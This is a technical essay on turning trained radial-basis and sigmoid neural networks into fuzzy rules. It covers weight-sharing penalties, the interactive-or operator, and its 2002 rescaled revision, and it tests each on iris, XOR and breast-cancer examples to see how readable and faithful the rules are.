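Jin and Sendhoff tested the method on the Mackey-Glass equation, which models the production of blood cells with a time delay. Its solutions can be chaotic, and researchers often use them to test prediction methods. The network had three inputs and six hidden units, and they trained it on 500 samples and tested it on another 500. Before retraining, its mean absolute error was about 0.008, on a series whose values span roughly one unit.

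Translating this network unit by unit gives six rules with 18 separate Gaussians. Retraining reduced it to five rules that share fuzzy sets. Most of the gain in readability comes from the shared sets, since having one fewer rule hardly helps a reader. The test is also small. With only six units and three inputs, the network was already close to readable before retraining.

In an earlier version of this work, *An approach to rule-based knowledge extraction*, Jin, von Seelen and Sendhoff generated a fuzzy system and optimised it by an evolutionary method. They then converted it to a radial-basis network to refine it, and used the penalty, which they called adaptive weight sharing, to get understandable rules back. Because this network started as a set of rules, it may be easier to turn into rules than one that started with random centres.

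### The price in accuracy

If the first round of training reached the network's lowest possible training error, the penalty cannot lower that error. The network may still perform better on new data, because shared sets give it less freedom to fit noise.

Destercke and his co-authors found such an improvement. They started from a method that places a Gaussian at every data point and then selects the most useful rules. They replaced the Gaussians with a few triangular sets per input, whose grades add up to 1 everywhere. When they predicted the fuel consumption of cars, the average number of sets per input fell from 86.8 to 3.3 and the number of rules from 183 to 19, while the error index on test data fell from 3.31 to 3.03. When they predicted the performance of computer processors, the error index fell from 69.8 to 42.0, although the new rules left about 1 percent of the cases without a prediction.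 The average error on both problems was about the same as a neural network's.

These results show that rules can be readable without being less accurate, but not that a given network can be made readable without losing accuracy, because the researchers learned their rules from the data and never tried to reproduce a network. Triangular sets also put the system outside Jang and Sun's equivalence, which requires Gaussians.

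In 2026, Khaled and his co-authors tested how separating the fuzzy sets affects accuracy, using TSK systems of five rules on nine datasets. They rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and aimed for a distance of 0.5 between neighbouring sets, measured by Jin's distance d. Ordinary training produced average distances of only 0.08 to 0.16. They then tried two ways of moving the sets further apart and compared accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for.

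The first way was to add a penalty to the error, as in Jin and Sendhoff's J, but this penalty pushed neighbouring sets apart instead of pulling similar ones together. They tried 500 values of the penalty's weight on data from a power plant, and every model whose sets were more than 0.25 apart had an R² below 0.8, compared with 0.94 after ordinary training. None of the 500 models exceeded 0.84, even those whose sets were as close together as after ordinary training, so readability cannot account for the whole loss. Much of it probably came from minimising the error and the penalty as a single sum.

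Their second method alternated between a step to reduce the error and a step to adjust the distances between centres. It reached the target distance on all nine datasets. R² fell by no more than 0.02 on eight of them, and from 0.56 to 0.43 on the ninth, a dataset on aircraft wing noise.

The target average distance of 0.5 is less demanding than it sounds, because differences in width count towards it. If the five centres stay between 0 and 1, neighbouring centres are at most 0.25 apart on average, so neighbouring sets must differ in width by at least 0.25 on average to meet the target. A narrow set inside a wide one can therefore score well, even though a reader may struggle to name the two.

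With 50 rules, Khaled and his co-authors could not keep the sets distinct without leaving gaps in the range or giving up coherent meanings. The number of inputs mattered less, and a dataset with 81 inputs did not cause this problem. Penalties are still used. *KANFIS* (2026) describes a neuro-fuzzy system trained with two, one to limit each rule to two or three conditions and another to prevent several rules from describing the same region.

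### Whether the new rules explain the old network

Jang and Sun's result makes the new rules equivalent to the retrained network, provided that the sets within each group have become exactly equal. The rules are not equivalent to the original network, so if an engineer keeps using it, they describe a different model trained on the same data.

If the old network has a mean absolute error of 0.008 and the new one has an error of e on the same samples, their outputs differ by at most 0.008 + e on average over those samples. This bound does not apply to other inputs, where the two networks can differ much more. For example, the fan controller's old and new rules agree perfectly on the data, but only the old rules respond to temperature. Someone who read the new rules to learn how the old controller worked would wrongly conclude that temperature did not matter.

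Jin (2003), in *Interpretability improvement of RBF-based neurofuzzy systems using regularized learning*, describes the method as both a way to extract rules from networks and a way to improve neuro-fuzzy systems. The second description fits better because, unlike a unit-by-unit translation, the method needs training data and changes the function that the network computes. This makes it closer to building a readable model, starting from a network.

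### Hidden units that serve several classes

Shared fuzzy sets make rules easier to understand because the same label applies in several rules. McGarry and his co-authors studied a different kind of sharing that makes rules harder to understand, in which one hidden unit helps to decide between several classes.

Their networks sort inputs into classes and have one output for each class. Jin and Sendhoff first assumed that each hidden unit belongs to a single class, which they identified from its output weights. Each unit then gives one rule, which sets a range around the unit's centre for every input. The ranges have sharp edges, so the rules only approximate the network. The approach worked well on a standard dataset of iris flowers, where four units gave four rules that classified 93 percent of the flowers correctly, against 96 percent for the network. One rule assigns a flower to the species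 setosa if its petals are between about 0.5 and 2.1 centimetres long and three other measurements also fall within given ranges.

On harder problems the rules did much worse than the networks:

| Problem | Rules | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 93% | 96% |
| Sonar signals | 20 | 57% | 95% |
| Proteins in *E. coli* | 35 | 49% | 87% |
| Vowels (Deterding data) | 200 | 9% | 62% |

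McGarry and his co-authors attributed the loss of accuracy to hidden units that serve more than one class. To find these units, they wrote a second algorithm, which produces rules listing the hidden units that must be active together for each class. In the *E. coli* network, unit 20 appears in a rule for class 3 and in another for class 4. In several networks, up to 35 or 40 percent of the units were shared. These were mostly the less accurate networks, so the researchers suspected that poor training settings, such as a badly chosen width, might be partly responsible.

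Jang and Sun's equivalence still holds when classes share units. A shared unit becomes a fuzzy rule with a separate consequent for each class, such as "if x_1 is about 3 and x_2 is about 7, then add 0.6 to the score for class 3 and 0.5 to the score for class 4". The rule is exact, but a reader can no longer tell from it which class the input belongs to, because that depends on which other rules fire and how strongly. Jin and Sendhoff's penalty does not address this, because it acts on the fuzzy sets and does not constrain the consequents.

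The second algorithm's rules also show why accuracy is a poor test of an explanation. On a dataset of yeast proteins, the rules classified 66 percent of cases correctly and the network 57 percent. The rules must therefore disagree with the network on at least 9 percent of cases, so they do not describe the network faithfully, even though they are more accurate.

McGarry and Wermter (2005), in *Training without data*, met the same problem in going the other way, from fuzzy rules to a network. Their network diagnosed faults in industrial motors. It was trained on motors running at low speed and classified only 51 percent of cases correctly at high speed. They used an expert's fuzzy rules to work out how the readings for three of the faults would change with speed, and adjusted copies of the relevant hidden units to match. This raised accuracy to 75 percent.

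A third of the units in that network were shared. Unit 15, for example, responded to both unbalanced and misaligned motors, so adjusting it for one fault could have disturbed the diagnosis of the other. McGarry and Wermter gave each fault its own copy of every shared unit. In principle this prevents interference, but they still described the effects of so much sharing as an open issue. The copies make each unit's purpose clearer, but they also add rules to read.

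## The 1997 argument that sigmoid networks are not black boxes

In 1997, Benítez, Castro and Requena, of the University of Granada, looked for fuzzy rules that compute exactly the same function as a trained sigmoid network. They left the network unchanged, whereas Jin and Sendhoff, six years later, altered the network to make its rules readable. Sigmoid networks are harder to translate into rules than radial-basis networks because a sigmoid unit's output can't be written as a product with one factor per input.

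### Premises and conclusion

The reasoning in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black-Boxes* comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained network of a certain class computes the same function as a set of fuzzy rules.
2. People can understand fuzzy rules.
3. So people can understand the network, and it is not a black box.

In their abstract, Benítez and colleagues say neural networks are criticized as black boxes because nobody has offered a "satisfactory explanation of their behavior". Engineers often use the term differently, for a device whose inside nobody can inspect. A trained network is not a black box in that sense, since anyone who has it can read every weight and repeat every calculation.

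The second premise is not true of fuzzy rules in general. Watkins's two-rule system puts a whole network inside one fuzzy set, and ordinary rule bases can be hard to read because they are long. Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, remarks that large sets of fuzzy rules are often "as opaque as any black box solution based on neural networks". He adds that elaborate membership functions and unusual ways of combining conditions also make rules harder to follow. The argument therefore needs the narrower premise that people can understand the particular rules the theorem produces.

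The abstract also promises an automatic way to acquire knowledge. Builders of expert systems usually had to get their rules by questioning specialists, which was slow. If every trained network can be rewritten as rules, they could get the rules by training a network on examples instead. A computer could run these rules even if no one understood them, but a specialist would need to read and understand them to check them.

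### One rule for each hidden unit

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Write z_j for the weighted sum that reaches hidden unit j, including its bias τ_j:

z_j = w_j1·x_1 + … + w_jd·x_d + τ_j

If the network has several outputs, output k is y_k = Σ_j β_jk·σ(z_j), where β_jk is the weight from hidden unit j to output k. For each pair of a hidden unit and an output, write the rule

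If z_j is A, then y_k is β_jk

where A is the fuzzy set whose membership function is the logistic function σ. This is a legitimate fuzzy set because σ always lies between 0 and 1. The rule has a single proposition, so its firing strength is just σ(z_j). For output k an additive fuzzy system therefore gives Σ_j β_jk·σ(z_j), which is the network's own formula, and that completes the proof.

A network with three hidden units and two outputs gives six rules. With a single output there is one rule per hidden unit.

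Benítez and his co-authors call this construction trivial. It depends only on the logistic function's range, so it would work for any hidden unit whose output stays between 0 and 1. It also extends easily to units that use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, a unit with output weight β becomes a rule with consequent 2β, and the system subtracts the constant β from the total.

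The logistic curve approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so Benítez and colleagues treat a grade of 0.9 as clear membership in the fuzzy set A. Solving σ(z) = 0.9 gives z = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so they label the set "greater than approximately 2.2".

Suppose a network controls a humidifier. Its inputs are temperature t and humidity h, on scales where 0 is normal and 1 is clearly above normal. One hidden unit computes σ(2t − h) and has an output weight of 60. Its rule is "if 2t − h is greater than approximately 2.2, then the output is 60 percent". When t and h are both 1, the weighted sum is 1, so the rule fires at σ(1) = 0.731 and adds 43.9 to the output.

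In that example, the number 1 counts as "greater than approximately 2.2" to degree 0.73, 0 to degree 0.5, and even −2.2 to degree 0.1. Few people would use the phrase so loosely. "Greater than approximately 0" would match the curve better, since the grade passes one half at 0. The choice of 0.9 is also only a convention. Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, use 0.75 to label the curves in their rules. Using 0.75 for A would give "greater than approximately 1.1".

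### Splitting the weighted sum

The condition "2t − h is greater than approximately 2.2" is exact and short, but it combines two inputs, while an ordinary proposition concerns only one. With ten inputs the condition would be a sum of ten terms, perhaps in ten different units, and would look much like the weights the rule was supposed to explain. The second step of the 1997 construction splits the sum into separate propositions.

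The tool for this is f-duality. Let f be a one-to-one function, so that each of its outputs comes from exactly one input, and let ∘ be an operation that combines two inputs. The f-dual of ∘ is the operation ⊛ that does the corresponding job on the outputs:

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) ⊛ f(b)

Exactly one such operation exists. It computes p ⊛ q by applying the inverse of f to both numbers, combining the results with ∘, and then applying f. For f(u) = e^(−u), the f-dual of addition is multiplication, because e^(−(a+b)) = e^(−a)·e^(−b). Jang and Sun's result for radial-basis networks depends on this identity, which is why their rules need the product as "and".

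For the logistic function, let p = σ(a) and q = σ(b). From σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) it follows that

p/(1 − p) = e^a and q/(1 − q) = e^b

These ratios are the odds that correspond to p and q, in the sense in which a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Now let r = σ(a + b). Its odds are e^(a+b), which is e^a times e^b, so

r/(1 − r) = pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))

Solving for r gives

σ(a + b) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

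Benítez and colleagues call this operation interactive-or, or i-or. For more than two numbers, it equals the product of all of them divided by the sum of that product and the product of their complements.

In the humidifier example, σ(2t − h) is the interactive-or of σ(2t) and σ(−h). At t = 1 and h = 1 these are 0.881 and 0.269, and the formula gives

0.881 × 0.269 / (0.881 × 0.269 + 0.119 × 0.731) = 0.731

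The unsplit rule gave this same firing strength. The new rule has one proposition about temperature and one about humidity. It still equals the hidden unit exactly, and the number of rules stays the same.

Later researchers used f-duality and interactive-or too. For example, *Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* uses them to prove that an extended version of the sigmoid network equals a kind of fuzzy system.

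The f-dual of addition applies the inverse of f to each input, adds the results, and applies f to the sum. Every one-to-one function has such a dual, so its existence does not make it a connective that anyone would recognise. A rule that uses interactive-or is readable only if the operator has a meaning beyond this definition.

### A weighted vote

The table compares interactive-or with the usual versions of "and" (minimum and product) and "or" (maximum).

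| Degrees combined | Interactive-or | Minimum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Benítez and colleagues compare the operator to the refereeing of a scientific paper. Each referee gives the paper a mark between 0 and 1, and the editor combines the marks. Two favourable marks combine to give a higher mark than either alone, and two unfavourable marks give a lower one. A referee who gives 0.5 has no opinion and leaves the result unchanged. If one referee is as strongly in favour as another is against, their marks combine to give 0.5.

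Interactive-or behaves this way because it multiplies odds, and so adds their logarithms, called log-odds. A degree of 0.9 has log-odds of +2.2, a degree of 0.5 has 0, and a degree of 0.1 has −2.2. Combining two degrees of 0.9 gives log-odds of 4.4, which the logistic function σ converts to a degree of 0.988. In a rule taken from a network, the log-odds of the proposition about x_i are w_i·x_i. Each input therefore raises or lowers the total log-odds by an amount that depends on its weight, and σ converts the total to a degree.

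Such a vote is neither "and" nor "or". *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) describes an "and" as an operation whose result can be high only if all the values are high, and an "or" as one whose result is high if at least one value is. Interactive-or is not an "and", because it turns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.9 despite the low value, and it is not an "or", because it turns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.1 despite the high one.

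The operator accumulates weak support. Five propositions that are each true to degree 0.6 give 0.88, and twenty give 0.9997, whereas an average would give 0.6 in both cases. When a rule fires this way, no single condition explains why.

The neutral point at 0.5 also affects what a rule adds to the output. If temperature and humidity are both normal, both propositions of the humidifier rule have degree 0.5, and so does the whole rule. The rule then adds 30 to the output, although neither reading supports it. A reader would expect an unsupported rule to add nothing, and it would add almost nothing if its conditions were combined with the product and had degrees near 0.

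### Earlier versions of the operator

The 1997 abstract presents interactive-or as a new fuzzy operator, but Silvert had already published the formula in *Symmetric Summation* (1979). Mantas and colleagues, who also worked at the University of Granada, credit the formula to him and use his name for it, the symmetric sum. They cite the 1997 paper for the proof that the operator turns a sigmoid of a sum into a combination of sigmoids.

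The sum is symmetric with respect to "not". In fuzzy logic, "not A" has degree 1 − a when A has degree a. Replacing p and q by 1 − p and 1 − q swaps the two products in the formula, so the result changes from r to 1 − r. Negating every condition of a rule therefore negates its antecedent. This is not true of "and", because the negation of "hot and humid" is "not hot or not humid".

Mantas and colleagues classify the symmetric sum as a uninorm, an operator with a neutral value between 0 and 1. A uninorm acts like an "and" on degrees below the neutral value and like an "or" on degrees above it. When one degree is low and the other high, they compensate for each other. Their example is rating a car's overall quality from its separate features. With a t-norm (a fuzzy "and"), one bad feature makes the overall rating bad however good the others are, while with an "or", one good feature is enough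 to make it good. A uninorm combines the faults, then the merits, and then balances the two results.

Bayes' rule gives the same formula for combining two independent pieces of evidence when the probability before any evidence is 1/2. *A Study of Associative Evidential Reasoning* (2013) explains why 1/2 is not always the right neutral point. If only one person in a thousand has a disease, a finding that by itself raises the probability to 1/2 is strong support for the diagnosis. Under interactive-or, it would count as no support, and two such findings would still give 1/2. The paper rescales the degrees to move the neutral point to 0.001, and the two findings then give 0.999.

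The bias τ of a hidden unit plays a similar role. It is a constant vote added to the votes from the inputs, much as a doctor starts a diagnosis from how rare the disease is. With a bias of −6.9, the unit outputs 0.001 when all the other votes are 0.

This connection to evidence is the best argument that people could learn to use interactive-or. The operator is the same in every rule and every network, so a reader has to learn it only once. Its name can mislead, though, because a reader who takes it for a kind of "or" will expect one true condition to be enough.

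### Thresholds in place of weights

After the split, the proposition about input x with weight w is true to degree σ(wx). If w is positive, the degree reaches 0.9 when wx is about 2.2, so the proposition reads "x is greater than approximately 2.2/w". If w is negative, σ(wx) equals 1 − σ(|w|x), so the proposition reads "x is not greater than approximately 2.2/|w|".

| Weight on x | Proposition | Degree at x = 1 |
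|---|---|---|
| 4 | x is greater than approximately 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 1 | x is greater than approximately 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | x is greater than approximately 22 | 0.52 |
| −1 | x is not greater than approximately 2.2 | 0.27 |

This translation is reversible. A threshold of 22 means a weight of 2.2/22 = 0.1, and a "not" makes the weight negative. A unit with ten inputs has ten weights, and the ten thresholds in its rule contain the same information. Mantas and colleagues count the 1997 method among those that describe a network exactly, and summarise what such methods offer as "same comprehension, but with other words".

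Restating a rule in other words can still help. A threshold is in the units of its input, such as degrees or centimetres, so a reader can compare it with familiar values. A reader who knows the formula can also easily calculate an input's vote, which is 2.2 times x divided by the threshold.

But the scale is the reverse of what a casual reader would expect. The larger the threshold, the less the input matters, and an input with no influence would have an infinite threshold. The label also depends on the choice of 0.9. At the midpoint of the curve, where the degree is 0.5, every threshold would be 0/|w| = 0. The label would then fit the curve better, but it would show only the sign of the weight, whereas using 2.2 lets it show the weight's size too.

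### The iris rule

Benítez and colleagues tried the method on the iris dataset, where the task is to tell three species of flower apart by the length and width of their petals and sepals. One resulting rule contains the proposition "sepal-width is not greater than approximately 137.500".

The measurements are in centimetres. The six sample flowers listed in *An Introduction to Fuzzy System* have sepals between 2.7 and 3.5 centimetres wide. A sepal of 3 centimetres is not greater than 137.5, so a reader would take the proposition to be true of every iris to a degree of nearly 1.

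If the threshold of 137.5 was calculated without the bias, the weight is −2.2/137.5 = −0.016. For a sepal width of 3 centimetres, the weighted input is −0.048 and the degree of the proposition is σ(−0.048) = 0.488, which is close to the neutral value of 0.5. Between 2.7 and 3.5 centimetres the degree changes only from 0.489 to 0.486, so sepal width has almost no effect on this unit.

The mistake matters because the rule combines its conditions with interactive-or, under which a condition of degree 0.99 outweighs nearly everything else. Suppose the other conditions together give a degree of 0.2. Combining this with the sepal condition's true degree of 0.488 gives 0.19, so the rule fires weakly. A reader who took that degree to be 0.99 would get 0.96 and conclude that the rule fires strongly. With an ordinary "and", such as the product, a condition of degree 0.99 would barely change the result.

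The proposition has a degree of 0.5 at a sepal width of 0, and the degree falls as the width increases, so even a very narrow sepal cannot make it mostly true. Reaching 0.9 would require a width of −137.5 centimetres. For any input that is never negative, a proposition with "not" can only count against its rule, and one without "not" can only count in favour.

The problem comes partly from how the inputs are measured. If they are centred on 0, as in the humidifier example, each proposition can count for or against the conclusion, and weights of about 1 or more put the thresholds at values that the data can reach. The humidifier rule becomes "if the temperature is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or the humidity is not greater than approximately 2.2, then the output is 60 percent", which is at least not absurd.

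### The effect of the bias

A bias could change this reading of the iris rule, depending on where the translation puts it. Take a humidifier unit that computes σ(2t − h − 4). There are several exact ways to write its rule:

- Give the bias a proposition of its own, with a constant degree of σ(−4) = 0.018. The thresholds for temperature and humidity stay at 1.1 and 2.2.
- Attach the whole bias to the temperature. Its threshold rises to 3.1, and the one for humidity stays at 2.2.
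- Divide the bias equally between the two inputs. The thresholds become 2.1 and 0.2.

All three rules have the same firing strength for every input. The bias belongs to the unit as a whole, so the network gives no reason to divide it one way rather than another, and thresholds that include a share of it are partly arbitrary. A separate proposition for the bias avoids this. Mantas and colleagues do something similar in their translation, where the bias of a hidden unit is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

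If the sepal-width proposition had absorbed a bias of 3, its weight would be −0.038 instead of −0.016. Its degree at 3 centimetres would then be 0.95, and its wording would be accurate.

Dividing 2.2 by 0.016 gives exactly 137.5, as expected if the weight was recorded to three decimal places and the bias was left out. The neighbouring weights, 0.015 and 0.017, would give 146.667 and 129.412. The match is good evidence, though not proof, that no bias entered the threshold. In that case the degree of 0.488 is right, whether the unit had no bias or the rule dealt with it separately.

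### What the rules leave unexplained

A reader can say what each fuzzy set in the 1997 rules means, and draw its curve, without running the network, which is not possible with Watkins's two-rule system. Combining the conditions is harder. To find how strongly a rule fires, the reader has to convert each condition's degree of truth to log-odds, add them, and convert the total back, which is the same calculation the hidden unit performs.

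For this purpose the unsplit rule, which the authors thought trivial, is often clearer than the split one. "2t − h is greater than approximately 2.2" shows directly that one step of extra warmth offsets two steps of extra humidity. With the split rule, a reader has to work this out from the ratio of the thresholds, 1.1 and 2.2, and has to know that the smaller threshold belongs to the stronger input.

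Duch calls the operator interesting but objects that the result does not show why sigmoid functions are so important, or how networks relate to ordinary logical rules with sharp boundaries. His own account starts from uncertain measurements. Many cinemas have a sharp rule that admits anyone who is at least 16, but the person at the door can only estimate a customer's age. The probability that the customer meets the rule then rises smoothly with the estimated age.

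If measurement errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the measured value is x, the probability that the true value exceeds a is within 0.01 of σ(1.7(x − a)). A sigmoid unit thus behaves like a sharp rule applied to a noisy input. This interpretation gives the unit's degrees of truth a definite meaning, which the phrase "greater than approximately 2.2" does not. For a hidden unit with weighted sum z, σ(z) is roughly the probability that the true sum is above 0, if the error in z has a standard deviation of 1.7.

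Duch's account makes the small weight in the iris rule easy to interpret. The curve σ(0.016x) corresponds to the sharp condition "sepal width is above 0", measured with a typical error of 106 centimetres. An error that large would make the measurement uninformative about the flower, which is consistent with the network's near-neutral degree.

A further difficulty is that a network's behaviour often depends on several hidden units together. Duch notes that two sigmoid units can form a "soft window", which responds only within a certain range. For example, a network with the single input t might compute 50·σ(t + 1) − 50·σ(t − 1). Its output is 23.1 when t is 0 and only about 2 when t is 4 or −4. With one input there is only one place to put each bias, and the rules are:

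- If t is greater than approximately 1.2, then y is 50.
- If t is greater than approximately 3.2, then y is −50.

The network's output is high when t is near 0, but that region appears in neither rule. Someone who read only the first rule would expect the output to be near 50 at t = 4, where it is 2. A single rule of the kind Jang and Sun derived, "if t is about 0, then y is about 23", would describe the network better, though not exactly.

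The theorem therefore proves the first premise of the 1997 argument, but the iris example counts against the second. In 2002 Castro and Benítez, joined by Mantas, revised the rules to bring their thresholds into the range of the inputs.

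## The 2002 revision that fits the rules to the range of the inputs

The iris rule's threshold of 137.5 centimetres is far longer than any real sepal. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*, Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) set out to remove such thresholds. They kept one rule per hidden unit and an exact match with the network, but rescaled the conditions so that each threshold falls within the range of its input. This required a new operator in place of interactive-or.

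### Rescaling the conditions

In the 1997 rules, the condition on an input x with weight w is true to degree σ(wx), and its label gives the threshold 2.2/|w|. Multiplying the weight by a scale factor k changes the degree to σ(kwx) and the threshold to 2.2/(k|w|), so if k is greater than 1, the curve is steeper and the threshold is smaller.

For a hidden unit that computes σ(0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2), where both inputs run from 0 to 2, the original thresholds are 4.4 and 5.5, which neither input can reach. With k = 5, the conditions become "x_1 is greater than approximately 0.88" and "x_2 is greater than approximately 1.1".

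Interactive-or no longer gives the right firing strength for the rescaled conditions. If x_1 is 2 and x_2 is 1, the hidden unit outputs σ(1.4) = 0.80, but interactive-or combines the conditions' degrees, σ(5) = 0.993 and σ(2) = 0.881, into σ(7) = 0.999. Interactive-or adds the conditions' log-odds, which rescaling has multiplied by k = 5. The new operator therefore has to divide the sum by k before converting it back to a degree.

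Dividing log-odds by k is the same as taking the k-th root of the odds. For two degrees p and q, the operator is therefore

p ⊛ q = (pq)^(1/k) / [(pq)^(1/k) + ((1 − p)(1 − q))^(1/k)]

With more conditions, both products include all of them. In the example, the operator gives σ(7/5) = 0.80, the same value as the network. When k is 1, the operator reduces to interactive-or.

The scale factor k does not change what the network or the rules compute. It only determines how much of each weight appears in the labels and how much in the operator, and any positive k gives an exact translation.

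A single factor may not suit every condition in a rule, because it changes all the thresholds in the same proportion. For example, weights of 4 and 0.1 give thresholds of 0.55 and 22. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, k must be at least 22 to bring the second threshold into range, but the first then drops to 0.025. Nearly every value of the first input then counts as high, and an input of only 0.1 makes its condition true to degree 0.9998.

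Using a separate factor for each condition would solve this, but the operator would then have to divide each condition's log-odds by a different number. In the extreme case, all the conditions could have the same threshold, and the operator would contain all the differences between the weights. The labels would look sensible, but a reader would learn only the sign of each weight from them.

### Buying a car

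Castro and colleagues explain the operator with the example of choosing a car, which Mantas and colleagues later reused. The buyer rates each feature, such as security, comfort or acceleration, from 0 to 1 and combines the ratings into an overall judgment of the car.

The scale factor k sets how far the marks reinforce one another. If a car gets 0.7 for each of three features, interactive-or gives a verdict of 0.93. With k = 3 the verdict is 0.7, and with k = 5 it is 0.62. When k equals the number of conditions, the operator averages their log-odds, so equal marks produce a verdict of the same value. Many buyers would find that more natural than interactive-or, which rates a car as almost perfect if it has enough slightly good features.

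But the new operator is not associative, so the result depends on how the marks are grouped. Let k be 2, and suppose a car scores 0.9 for security, 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for acceleration. Combining all three marks at once gives 0.75, which is fairly good. Combining security and comfort first gives 0.9, and then adding acceleration lowers the score to 0.5, which is neutral.

Readers often understand a long rule by summarising part of it. A doctor with nine medical measurements might first judge the four that concern cell shape, then the other five, and then combine the two judgements. This gives the right firing strength with interactive-or, but generally not with the new operator unless the doctor keeps track of the scaling at each stage.

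Ordinary averages are not associative either, and people cope by averaging all the numbers at once. Combining conditions is harder here because k need not equal the number of conditions and can vary from rule to rule. The best defence of interactive-or was that a reader has to learn it only once, but after the revision the reader may need a different k for the next rule.

The operator also has no neutral element. With k = 2, combining 0.9 with 0.5 gives 0.75, whereas interactive-or would leave 0.9 unchanged. It therefore lacks two of the four properties that Mantas and colleagues use to define a uninorm, the class of operators that contains interactive-or. In their own 2006 translation, they returned to the unscaled version.

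### Biases as defaults

A network usually adds a constant b, the output bias, to its output. Castro and colleagues turn this bias into the rule "if true, then y is b". The antecedent always has degree 1, so the rule adds b to the output for every input. They call it a default because the system would output b if no other rule fired.

For a hidden unit, the bias τ sets a default firing strength, σ(τ), at which the rule fires when every input is 0.

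A default rule makes sense only if the other rules add almost nothing to the output under normal conditions. Suppose the humidifier controller has the default rule "if true, then the output is 10 percent" and the rule "if 2t − h is greater than approximately 2.2, then the output is 60 percent". Without a hidden bias, the second rule adds 30 percentage points under normal conditions, so the output is 40 percent instead of 10. With a hidden bias of −4, the second rule's firing strength under those conditions is 0.018, so the output is 11 percent.

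The default also depends on where each input's scale has its zero. A unit that computes σ(0.5t − 12) from a temperature in degrees Celsius has a default firing strength of 0.000006, which is its value in a room at freezing point. If an engineer instead measures temperature as the difference from 20 degrees, the same unit becomes σ(0.5t − 2) and its default is 0.12, which is more useful for understanding how the controller behaves in an ordinary room. Interpreting biases as defaults therefore works best when the inputs are centred on typical values, as was also true of interpreting the thresholds in the 1997 rules.

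### The XOR network

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a standard small test for neural networks. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if both inputs are 0 or both are 1. Castro and colleagues translated a network with two hidden units that solves it. The revision changed the thresholds as follows:

| Hidden unit | Input | 1997 threshold | 2002 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x_1 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
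| First | x_2 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Second | x_1 | 0.39 | 0.456 |
| Second | x_2 | 0.40 | 0.464 |

If the labels still mark a degree of 0.9, the scale factor is about 1.92 for the first unit and 0.86 for the second. The second unit's thresholds were already between 0 and 1, and rescaling raised them slightly.

The thresholds imply input weights of about 1.5 in the first unit and 5.6 in the second, but they do not determine the biases or the consequents. If all four weights are positive, biases of −2.2 and −2.8, consequents of −3.2 and 2, and an output bias of 0.2 complete a network that computes XOR. Its revised rules are:

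- If true, then y is 0.2.
- If x_1 is greater than approximately 0.76 ⊛ x_2 is greater than approximately 0.77, then y is −3.2. (Default firing strength 0.10.)
- If x_1 is greater than approximately 0.456 ⊛ x_2 is greater than approximately 0.464, then y is 2. (Default firing strength 0.06.)

On the four possible inputs, the last two rules fire at these strengths:

| x_1 | x_2 | Rule for −3.2 | Rule for 2 | Output |
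|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

The firing strengths make the solution fairly clear. One rule raises the output when at least one input is 1. The other lowers it, most strongly when both inputs are 1, where it cancels the first rule's increase.

The rules alone do not make this clear. Their conditions differ only in the thresholds, and an input of 1 exceeds all four thresholds while an input of 0 exceeds none. When x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0, each rule has one true condition and one false condition, so a reader would have no reason to expect one rule to fire at 0.33 and the other at 0.94. The difference comes from the scale factors and the biases, and to find it a reader would have to do the same arithmetic as the network.

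The revision corrects one misleading label. An input of 1 is not greater than 1.46, yet it satisfied the original condition to degree 0.82. After rescaling, the threshold is 0.76 and the degree is 0.95, so the degree matches the wording. The mismatch remains for an input of 0, which is below the threshold but has degree 0.5 at any scale.

Rescaling also makes it harder to compare an input's influence in the two rules. With the 1997 thresholds, the first unit's were 3.7 times as large as the second's, which correctly indicated that its weights were 3.7 times smaller. After rescaling, they are only 1.7 times as large, so a reader also needs the scale factors to make the comparison.

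### The breast-cancer network

Castro and colleagues also translated a network that classifies breast tumours from nine inputs. It had two hidden units and correctly classified 450 of its 457 training examples (98.468 percent). The standard dataset of this kind comes from the University of Wisconsin, and its inputs are scores for features of a cell sample, such as clump thickness and the uniformity of cell size.

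Each hidden unit gives a rule with nine conditions. With letters in place of the thresholds, such a rule begins:

If the clump thickness is [not] greater than approximately a_1 ⊛ the uniformity of cell size is [not] greater than approximately a_2 ⊛ the uniformity of cell shape is [not] greater than approximately a_3 ⊛ …

Six more conditions follow before the consequent. The word "not" appears wherever the weight is negative.

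In 2006 Mantas, who worked on both papers, wrote with colleagues that the number of conditions makes the fuzzy system complex to understand. A network with m hidden units and n inputs produces m × n conditions. Two rules with 18 conditions may still seem manageable next to the rule bases of 200 or 300 rules that McGarry and his co-authors extracted from radial-basis networks.

The rules contain at least as many numbers as the network. With a single output, the network has 18 input weights, two hidden biases, two output weights and an output bias, for a total of 23. The rules have 18 thresholds, two default firing strengths, two consequents and a default output, also 23. The two rules' scale factors bring their total to 25.

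Castro and colleagues left it to a specialist doctor to interpret the rules. This is reasonable, since judging whether a rule agrees with medical knowledge usually takes medical training. But it means they did not test the most important claim, that a specialist would understand the network better from the rules than from its weights.

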